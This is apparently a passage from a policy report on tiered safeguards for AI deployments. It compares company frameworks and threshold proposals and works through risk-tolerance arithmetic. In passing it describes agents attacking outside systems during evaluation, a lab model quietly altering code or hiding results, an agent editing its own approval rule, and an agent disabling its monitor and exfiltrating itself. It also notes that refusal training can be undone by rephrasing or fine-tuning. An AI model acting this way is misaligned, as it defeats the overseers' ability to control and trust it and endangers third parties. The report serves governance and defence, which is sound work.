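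A model used inside a laboratory can also affect its successors. Transformer describes how it might quietly alter experimental code or hide inconvenient results. Anthropic has reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code. Clymer and colleagues suggest the volume of agent-written code as one sign that their first threshold is near, although the share of code agents write does not by itself show how much productivity a company would lose without the agents.

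The minimum controls should therefore apply from the first time anyone runs a model with tools, including in evaluations. The agents that attacked outside systems in July 2026 were being evaluated at the time, so a check only before public release would have come too late. Researchers may start hundreds of runs in a week and could not fill in a form for each, but the agencies' practices allow one risk assessment to cover several runs. A developer could approve a standard test environment once and require a new check only when a run needs wider access.

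Governments face the same problem of timing. Clymer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the British and American institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to track a company's internal systems. California's summaries of internal risk are a first step, but they arrive every few months, which is too slow to help if an agent escapes in an afternoon. Incident reporting has to cover internal deployments from the start.

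Once people have downloaded a model with open weights, the developer cannot log its use, restrict its network access, shut it down or take back the release. Of the nine controls, only the check before release works fully, so the developer has to rely on it almost entirely. For this reason, the Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance recommended that developers of frontier models start with staged or restricted access.

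Developers can try to build protection into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data. The AI Security Institute tested this on open-weight protein models and found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable after further training. General language models could behave differently from these specialised models, but the results are still a reason to include a retraining attempt in release checks.

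Open models also limit what minimum controls on closed models can achieve. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, R's access controls keep a given level of cyber ability away from attackers for months rather than years. That delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to fix flaws.

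Whoever runs an open model could take over the other controls. A hosting firm can keep logs, authenticate users and stop a job, but a private individual with enough hardware will do these things only by choice, and no realistic minimum requirement covers that case.

Downstream operators, the businesses that build products on a developer's model, create a gap in logging that contracts can narrow. Suppose a logistics company connects P's model to its booking system. The developer can see the prompts and answers but may not know that one answer cancelled forty shipments. The company knows about the cancellations but can't see warning signs in other customers' traffic, so neither has a complete log. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) acknowledges that filters and user monitoring may also be relevant to developers who configure their own deployments, but this leaves open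 who is responsible for what.

A contract could settle that by assigning each of the nine controls to one party. The developer would secure the weights and be able to suspend the service. The logistics company would limit what the model can do in its booking system, record each action, and name an owner whom the developer can reach. Each would report incidents to the other. For R, the contract should also make customers record which systems they told the model to test, because the developer cannot otherwise tell an authorised test from an attack.

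## What each tier adds, and when a deployment changes tier

With only the nine minimum controls in place, Q could still break a training system before anyone read the log, and any customer with a valid account could use R to attack a hospital. Tier-specific measures deal with these dangers. A scheme can give every deployment in a tier the same measures, or choose measures according to which dimension is high.

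### One package, or measures for each dimension

Suppose the top tier requires background checks on users, monitoring for misuse, human approval of consequential actions, and an outside review before launch. Q and R are both rated 4, so every one of these controls applies to both.

Q needs human approval. Background checks add little, since Q's users are employees whom the company has already screened, and misuse monitoring would mostly record engineers doing their jobs. Human approval is the problem for R. A customer who tests a large network might have R try 2,000 possible exploits in a night. At one minute each, approving them would take more than 33 hours, so the approver would probably start approving them without checking.

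If the dimension determines the measures, Q's 4 for loss of control leads to tighter permissions and human approval. Q can prepare a change to the training infrastructure, but an engineer has to apply it. R's 4 for cyber leads to user vetting and misuse monitoring, which compares the systems R attacks with those the customer is authorized to test. P's 3 for manipulation leads to limits on bulk messaging.

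The single package is easier to inspect, because each tier has only one list, and it still helps when the assessor has focused on the wrong dimension. If R enters a stranger's network by its own mistake, vetting the customer will not have prevented it, but requiring human approval might have. The highest rating, which already determines who approves a launch, could therefore also determine the measures that help against any danger, such as outside review.

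OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) chooses measures by dimension. A "High" rating has different consequences in each of its three categories:

| Category rated High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
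| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

Cybersecurity has an extra requirement to address risks that interact. A model with strong cyber skills that can also work alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk.

The last row is a weak point. OpenAI rates self-improvement High when a model has the same effect as giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Q's model could reach that level without strong cyber skills, and the table would then require only security controls for an agent that can change the company's infrastructure. OpenAI lists a possible remedy, which is to require a report on misalignment safeguards when a model capable of long-range autonomy rates High in any category.

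### The main measures and the threats they answer

| Measure | Main threat | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and classifiers | Misuse by the public | P |
| User vetting | Misuse of a hazardous ability by a customer | R |
| Staged release | Failures that nobody predicted | P and R |
| Protection of model weights | Theft | All three |
| Human approval | Harmful actions by the system itself | Q |
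| External review | The developer's own mistakes and bias | Q and R |
| Withholding release | Danger that the other measures cannot reduce enough | Any |

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but does not remove its ability to answer them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo refusal training, and that users can sometimes get around it by rephrasing requests or splitting them into steps. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that check prompts and answers. An attacker then has to defeat both the model's training and the classifier. Neither safeguard works well for R, because a defender and a thief can ask for the same exploit in the same words.

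Removing the dangerous knowledge would be more thorough, but it is hard. Developers can filter training data, make a model "unlearn" a subject, or distil a large model into a small one that, for example, is good at medical diagnosis but knows little about weapons. The Forum warns that the knowledge that helps someone modify a pathogen also helps others develop vaccines. A little retraining may restore what a model has unlearned, and a user can paste the missing knowledge into the prompt. Developers currently rely more on measures they apply after deployment.

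User vetting suits R because it bases the decision on the person rather than the request. R also needs misuse monitoring, since one dishonest customer or stolen login could still be enough to cause harm.

In a staged release, a developer might offer R to twenty customers, then two hundred, then a thousand. The early stages reveal faults while few people can exploit them, and give defenders time to fix the flaws R finds. According to a comparison of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Meta listed staged release in 2025 as a way to prepare the outside world. Each stage needs a condition for moving to the next, such as a month without an attack on an unauthorised target, because otherwise staging only slows the launch.

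Higher tiers should require model weights to be protected against more capable thieves. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to security levels from RAND, a research organisation, that grade protection by the kind of attacker it can stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind did not list the specific measures at each level because it expected them to change substantially. Leaving them out keeps the framework current, but outsiders cannot check whether DeepMind has done what a level requires.

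Human approval works only if people have time to think. Suppose Q makes 400 changes a day. An engineer can't examine all of them, but could properly review the ten that affect permissions, monitoring or a live training run. The scheme should therefore define "consequential" by what an action affects and whether anyone can reverse it.

External review can reveal, in any dimension, that the developer tested the wrong thing or excused a bad result, but it doesn't stop an attack by itself. Withholding release is the last resort, and it has no effect on Q, which the developer never planned to release. For internal systems, the equivalent is to stop using or training the model.

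### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind apply them

OpenAI's High level covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Critical level covers capabilities that open a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, and the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

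The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four risk levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a 2025 commentary on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Low and Medium had little practical effect, since every capable model was at least Medium, but argues that they helped people judge how dangerous a model was. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another forum post from that year, makes the more serious complaint that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards were sufficient. It also warns that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, on 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

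Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to having one package of controls per tier. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, AI Safety Level 3 combined a security standard with a deployment standard. The deployment standard included several layers of defence, attack testing, rapid fixes, monitoring and rules for trusted users. The Future of Life Institute criticised these as general outcomes that outsiders could not measure.

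Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new structure probably describes each risk more fully than a numbered level could, but the weaker pledge makes it harder to predict what Anthropic will do when a report is alarming.

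Google DeepMind (2025) sets Critical Capability Levels in each domain and applies some mitigations before a model reaches them, as part of normal development. If a model does reach one, the company reviews a safety case before deployment and updates it afterwards if monitoring shows a problem. DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one cyber level but not the level itself, so the company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework added a new kind of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains, whereas OpenAI has removed two. Other schemes would do well to copy DeepMind's alerts, because a developer that waits until a model reaches the critical level may have no safeguards ready.

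### Two releases that tested the rules

In August 2026, OpenAI had to use its Critical level for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments.

The 2025 framework implied a halt, but it contained no Critical standard that OpenAI could meet to end one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It classed Astra as Critical for cyber on 1 September and began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities.

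Restricting only the dangerous functions is a sensible use of a risk profile, since most customers don't want to attack hardened systems. It is less reassuring that OpenAI had to decide, with the model almost ready to launch, which safeguards would be enough. A standard written in 2025 might have been wrong about the details, but nobody could have adjusted it to fit Astra.

Similarly, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards. If inherent risk determines the tier, these safeguards cannot lower Fable's tier, because a user who gets past them may reach abilities much like those of Mythos.

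Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to a weaker model, which makes false alarms less disruptive. A biology student whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer, so Anthropic can make the classifier more sensitive. But this works only if the classifier detects the sensitive request.

Vetting should also follow the profile. A hospital laboratory that needs help with pathogens has no obvious need for exploits, and a bank's security team has no need for virology. A developer that relaxes both biological and cyber safeguards for every trusted customer gives customers like these a dangerous ability they will never legitimately use.

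### Proposals for shared tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves who could have the stronger version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would give that choice to independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, and proposes three tiers of access:

| Tier | Purpose | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Learning | Education and AI literacy | Broad, and anonymous use is acceptable | Open |
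| 2, Exploration | Research and development | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| 3, Frontier | The most capable systems and the most consequential work | Vetted organisations only, with full records | Not downloadable |

MAIAM rates a system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field of use, and its declared purpose together with its demonstrated safety. The highest of the four ratings determines the tier. A developer can't avoid Tier 3 by describing a frontier model as a teaching aid, because a modest purpose never lowers the tier that capability requires. If a developer has not shown that its safeguards work, the assessor can place the system one tier higher until the developer does.

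The proposal suits R well, since R's danger depends mainly on who uses it, but it is too strict for P. If assessors judge P by its underlying frontier model, P belongs in Tier 3 and the public loses access, however good its filters are. Fable would have the same problem. MAIAM treats proof of safety mainly as a reason to widen access within a tier, so P's developer would have to offer the public a weaker model. This restriction may be right for abilities that could cause mass deaths, but it would also deprive people of help with tax forms and homework.

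MAIAM has a five-step autonomy scale, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change its own deployment. Q would rightly score high enough for Tier 3, but the Tier 3 measures would not be enough. Most of them control and record who uses a system, and Q's few users are not the main danger.

An unsigned US proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for a common hazard scale. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The proposal bases the scale on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against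 real incidents and publish them within six months.

Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check whether safeguards match each model's risk. The proposal compares them to the Pentagon staff who oversee production in weapons factories. The examiners would oversee national security matters but not content moderation or business decisions.

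A common scale would stop "High" from meaning release at one company and refusal at another. But the nuclear comparison is imperfect, because an inspector can weigh the plutonium in a building and estimate how far an accident would spread it, while there is no equally direct way to measure a model's ability to deceive. The proposal also assigns hazard levels to models, and because Q and P run on the same model, Q's permissions would have to count separately. It does not settle whether a model gets one level or one for each threat. With a single level, the agencies would have to write the kind of package that burdens R with Q's safeguards. The proposal omits manipulation, so P's most serious rating would not lead to any measure.

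The examiners are the best part because they could see a deployment's tools and permissions as the developer changes them. No published scale can track those changes.

### What should trigger a new rating

The examples below use the invented 1-to-4 scale.

| Trigger | Example | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | P gains web browsing and can run code | Cyber rises from 2 to 3, and loss of control from 1 to 2 |
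| New users | The developer opens Q to contractors at other firms | Cyber rises from 2 to 3, because more people could misuse its internal access |
| Fine-tuning | A business customer retrains P's model on its own records | Inherent ratings may stay the same, but refusals may weaken |
| New evidence | An outside study finds P far more persuasive than expected | Manipulation rises from 3 to 4 |
| Incident | Q edits the rule that decides which of its actions need approval | Any credit for the approval rule ends, and the residual loss-of-control rating returns to 4 |

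The new tools leave P's highest rating at 3. In a scheme with one package of safeguards per tier, P's developer would not have to add anything, even though P could now run attack code. If the scheme instead sets safeguards separately for each dimension, the developer would have to add cyber safeguards because P's cyber rating has risen.

The risk from fine-tuning is easy to overlook because the customer may have no bad intentions. MAIAM cites experiments by Qi and colleagues in which even harmless training data weakened a model's safety behaviour. It also cites Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can retest the new version and withdraw it, but one that releases open weights may never know that the new version exists.

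Companies have mostly tied reassessment to changes in the model. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, full testing began after six months of fine-tuning or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power. These triggers respond to a stronger model, but they don't cover new tools added to an unchanged model. A deployment scheme therefore needs its own trigger, tied to the register. Any change to the tools, permissions or users listed there should lead to a check of the affected ratings before the change takes effect.

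Small changes can also add up, even if none seems important on its own. Anthropic required its leaders to reapprove safeguards at least once a year, which is a useful backstop but too infrequent for an agent like Q, whose permissions may change weekly.

### Who can raise or lower a tier

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision after consulting internal and external experts. In both cases, the people who made the final decision were responsible for the company's success.

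Raising a tier should be easier than lowering it. Q's named owner should be able to raise Q's rating and suspend its permissions immediately, at any hour. Doing so by mistake wastes some engineering time, but staff can correct it later. Lowering a rating by mistake removes protection, so any reduction should require new evidence and approval from someone outside the product team.

Good evidence for moving a deployment to a lower tier might be a change in the deployment itself, such as removing Q's permission to apply its own changes, or a better test that settles a doubt, such as OpenAI's doubt about Astra. Six months without a detected incident is weaker evidence, because the monitors may have missed one.

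Governments could decide the most serious cases. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it could foresee serious harm in the near term, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model.

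This protects companies from arbitrary orders, but a court case is a slow way to deal with a running agent. The bill would also require outside evaluators to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours, though even that is a long time for Q. The power to block a model is a useful last resort, but companies would make nearly all tier decisions themselves.

### How commercial pressure affects the decision

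A company can usually get the tier it wants without breaking its rules, by choosing the lower of two defensible ratings, accepting a safeguard on weak evidence, or changing the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI revised its rules in 2025 to let it consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

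The argument for such a clause is reasonable. If a dangerous ability is already on sale, one careful company's refusal to offer it may prevent little harm, and it gives customers to a less careful rival. But every company can use the same argument, and the least careful one then sets the standard for all of them. A second dangerous model can also add harm, because it may have weaker filters or reach people the first did not. Anthropic's new condition for pausing has the same weakness, since the company is least likely to have a significant lead when competition is fiercest.

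In November 2026, Anthropic went public in what CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action* (2026) described as the largest initial public offering in history. OpenAI released a new model the same week. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reported that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each capability threshold. They called for shared standards so that the more cautious companies would not lose out.

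Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own proposals the same day. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The assessments would cover Q, which a rule about public release would miss. The wait would give testers time to find problems in a model before it could influence the next one.

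Anthropic has already postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Phillips reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on successors. These delays are a real sacrifice for a company that had just sold shares to the public. But 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for everyone, and Anthropic can shorten its own wait whenever a rival gets ahead.

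## Where the cut-offs come from

A company that sets its own cut-offs can move them under commercial pressure. Outsiders can judge such a change only if they know why the company chose the original cut-off. Published frameworks rarely explain this. They describe what a model must be able to do before stronger measures apply, but not how much risk the company accepts or how well the measures must work.

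### From tolerated harm to a cut-off

Other dangerous industries start from a *risk tolerance*, the highest risk they will accept, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to AI. Once someone has set a tolerance, the developer chooses two measurable proxies. The *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and the *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the number of conversations each month in which a user gets past them.

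Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs. The risk threshold is therefore the cut-off between two tiers, and the control threshold is the strength of safeguard that the higher tier requires. Any two of the tolerance, the cut-off and the required strength determine the third. If the safeguards cannot reach the required strength, Campos and colleagues would halt development until they can.

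An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a regulator tolerates 0.0001 biological catastrophes a year from P, the public chat assistant, which is one in 10,000 years. Experts estimate that 50 groups a year make a serious attempt to misuse P, and that P's help adds 0.0002 to each group's chance of success. Without safeguards, the risk is

50 × 0.0002 = 0.01 catastrophes a year,

or one a century. That is 100 times the tolerance, so the safeguards must stop 99% of the attempts.

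If P added only 0.000002 to each group's chance, the risk would be 50 × 0.000002 = 0.0001. P would then meet the tolerance without any safeguards, so the cut-off is 0.000002.

| Chance of success that P adds to each attempt | Catastrophes a year without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 0.0001 | None |
| 0.00002 | 0.001 | 90% |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 99% |
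| 0.002 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

The last row also covers the case in which the experts' estimate of 0.0002 is ten times too low. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts would then leave ten times the tolerated risk. To bring the risk down to the tolerated level, they would have to stop 99.9%, letting through one attempt in 1,000 instead of one in 100.

An "attempt" here is a group's whole effort, which may include thousands of prompts. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful prompts and a group sends 100 different ones, the group has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each prompt's chance of success is independent. A developer that reports blocking 99% of harmful prompts has therefore not shown that it stops 99% of attackers.

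Nobody can measure an added chance of 0.000002 directly, so the developer needs a test score that corresponds to it. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts in a Delphi survey, which collects estimates over several rounds. The experts might decide which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of planting malware in a large company by 10 percentage points. A set of such tasks would have a real-world meaning that most benchmarks lack.

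*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example of paired thresholds for cyber risk. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the developer must protect its weights to a specified security level to keep the annual chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. By mid-2026, leading models scored about 93% on Cybench. A 60% cut-off would now put all of them in the same tier, so a developer has to replace its indicators when leading models all pass the cut-offs.

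The tolerance also has to cover everything that contributes to the same harm. If ten deployments each used up a tolerance of 0.0001, the public would face a total risk of 0.001. Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among a model's capabilities. That works within one company, but only a regulator could divide the budget among competitors.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

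Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such limits *risk thresholds*. Most AI companies' cut-offs are instead *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model can do.

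Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle. Such thresholds make a company decide in advance how much harm is too much, which leaves less room to excuse a bad result later. They also help the company spend consistently on safety, since it can see whether another million dollars would prevent more harm in cyber or in biology. And they leave the company free to change safeguards if a better one appears.

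Risk thresholds depend on estimates of AI risk, which are highly unreliable, and a company that must stay below a threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures to require.

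This is the right compromise for now. A test can show whether a model helps novices, but a developer cannot use a line such as "meaningful help to novices" to decide whether its filter should stop 90% or 99.9% of attempts. The developer needs at least a rough tolerance to decide that.

Few companies have published anything close to a defined risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

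The criteria came from SaferAI's own framework, and the scores reflect what companies had written rather than what they did. Still, copying a competitor will not help a developer much in setting cut-offs. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting cut-offs.

### Risk beyond what is already available

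Some companies count only marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what existing tools already allow. Comparing marginal risk with a fixed tolerance does not prevent "risk creep". Suppose ten developers in turn release models that each add 0.00009 catastrophes a year. Each increase is below the tolerance of 0.0001, but together they add 0.0009, nine times the tolerance. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

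Marginal risk is still useful for deciding which safeguards are worth their cost. The tolerance should apply to total risk, measured against a fixed baseline such as a world without general-purpose AI. If competitors have already used up the tolerance, a developer can argue that its model adds little risk, but it should have to do so openly, and a regulator should decide whether to accept the argument.

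### A proposal for common cut-offs

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to derive minimum cut-offs that every developer could share, though a company could still set stricter ones. They illustrate the need with two models from April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold.

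For cyber and biological misuse, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this for each type of attack, add up the harm that AI contributes, and multiply by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. For cyber, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the central results are as follows.

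| Who can use the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount of damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Safeguards would have to cut the exposure from public access to about 1.5% to get below that amount. With this threshold, an auditor could test the vetting for R, the cyber model for vetted defenders, by checking how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often customers lose control of their accounts, and how often monitoring misses an attack.

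The comparison with $1 billion is loose, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, because the law refers to a single incident and their totals cover a whole year of mostly small crimes. The table also counts only misuse by criminals, so its tiny figure for internal use does not measure the risk from Q, the internal coding agent, whose main danger is its own actions.

The proposed cyber cut-off is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on these dollar figures. A model crosses the lowest cut-off if it completes the whole attack at a measurable rate using at most 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten trials and Mythos Preview in six of ten. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. Higher cut-offs would cover models that find unknown flaws by themselves and models that break into well-defended targets.

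Going from never completing the simulated attack to sometimes completing it is a clear change that outsiders can check, but the harm model doesn't justify drawing the line there. Under that model, an AI model that never completes the attack would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly through phishing and other common crimes. A cut-off based on $1 billion of harm would be much lower.

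The statistical rule also needs repair, because one lucky run can still decide the result. Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but one success in any number of trials satisfies that. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would work better. Two successes in ten trials would pass, with a lower end of about 3%, but one would not.

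They propose no working cut-off for biological weapons. Estimates of cybercrime risk can be checked against past attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that every input to an estimate is a judgement. Existing tests mostly measure planning and design, whereas the hardest obstacles are acquiring, preparing and spreading an agent. In Anthropic's trials, experts' laboratory protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were so small that chance could explain both the increase and the decrease.

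Anterola and colleagues want a cut-off that applies when simulations based on expert estimates show, even after allowing for uncertainty, that AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack by a set factor, such as two, and that the gain comes mainly from the hardest stages. No one has yet published the estimates this requires. Acknowledging this gap is more useful than inventing a number, but biology still needs a provisional cut-off because developers already treat several models as dangerous in that field.

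The proposed cut-off for automated AI research is based on the speed of progress because such research has no single route to harm. A developer crosses it if its models improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's framework, which refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's policy refers to twice the normal rate over a year, which produces one extra year's worth of progress, the same amount as five times the rate for three months.

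The calculation for Mythos Preview uses a score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, not enough to put the model over the cut-off.

The two rules can give different results for the same amount of extra progress. A company that doubled its rate of progress and kept it there for a year would meet the speed condition in Anthropic's policy but never the common one. A better rule would measure the extra progress itself, whether it came in three months or twelve. The proposed test also detects an acceleration only after it has happened. And it can't distinguish an acceleration caused by AI from one caused by buying more computers, although faster progress might justify more caution in either case.

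### What the EU Code and OpenAI's framework require

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers set the cut-offs themselves but are expected to justify their decisions. One of the Code's central measures, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), requires companies that sign it to base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

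METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer following the Code might write. For each systemic risk, the hypothetical developer:

- defines tiers by capability, with at least one tier beyond what its current models can do
- lists the measures that each tier requires
- explains how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable
- adds a safety margin that reflects how uncertain the assessment is
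- estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

The extra tier is a valuable requirement as long as the developer also writes the safeguards for it. OpenAI had a Critical level long before Astra approached it, but had no finished standard for the safeguards at that level.

METR gives an example of a measurable cyber cut-off, which a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. An outsider could test whether a model reaches this cut-off, but the draft does not derive the eight hours from a tolerated level of harm. METR also cautions that the listed measures might not be enough for their tiers. A developer could therefore adopt the whole structure and still have cut-offs that nobody can justify.

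OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote partly to meet the Code, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These figures determine which harms are serious enough to count, but they aren't a risk tolerance because they don't include a probability. Two developers could use the same definition of a catastrophe while one accepted a yearly chance of one in a million and the other accepted one in a hundred.

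For three of its four kinds of risk, all except manipulation, OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm. It doesn't publish a limit for the probability, but it commits to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Documenting the conditions is more useful, because the company then knows in advance what should make it reconsider. For R, one such condition might be that a customer had resold access.

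### Numbers, scenarios and benefits

In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to discuss how to define tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) reports their advice. Developers should use numbers where they can, and cyber risk is the best candidate because security teams already record attacks. Smaller AI-enabled attacks are also likely to come before the largest ones, giving assessors a chance to correct their estimates.

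Where numbers would be too uncertain, Caputo and colleagues recommend using representative scenarios. The full scenario defines the top tier, and partial versions define the lower ones. For Q, the top tier might cover an agent that disables its monitor and copies itself to an outside server, while a lower tier might cover one that disables the monitor but cannot copy itself out. If scenarios are not possible either, developers should use capabilities instead.

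This order of preference works well with a risk profile because R's cyber cut-off can be based on estimated damage and Q's loss-of-control cut-off on scenarios, without anyone having to convert one into the other.

Koessler and colleagues point out that anyone who sets a tolerance must decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. The Oxford group thought that benefits should count in principle, because people lose out when a useful system is held back. But it found benefits too hard to measure, and advised concentrating on harm until the methods for measuring them improve.

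That advice is too cautious for R. R's main benefit is preventing cyberattacks, so its benefit and harm can be measured in the same unit. If R's customers fix flaws that would have cost their users $2 billion, an assessor can weigh that against the damage R might enable. Anterola and colleagues count the defensive value of AI as zero in their main estimate, but say that a parallel estimate for defence is needed. P's benefits can't be weighed against its harms in this way, because no calculation can determine how many hours of homework help would justify one death from a biological attack.

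Even where benefits and harms are measured in the same units, they may fall on different people. A bank that uses R may become safer while a hospital that can't afford it faces better-equipped attackers. The assessor should therefore estimate harm first and record the benefits separately, so that whoever sets the tolerance can decide whether the benefits justify a higher one. If a developer could subtract expected benefits from its own risk estimate, an optimistic sales forecast might move a deployment into a lower tier.

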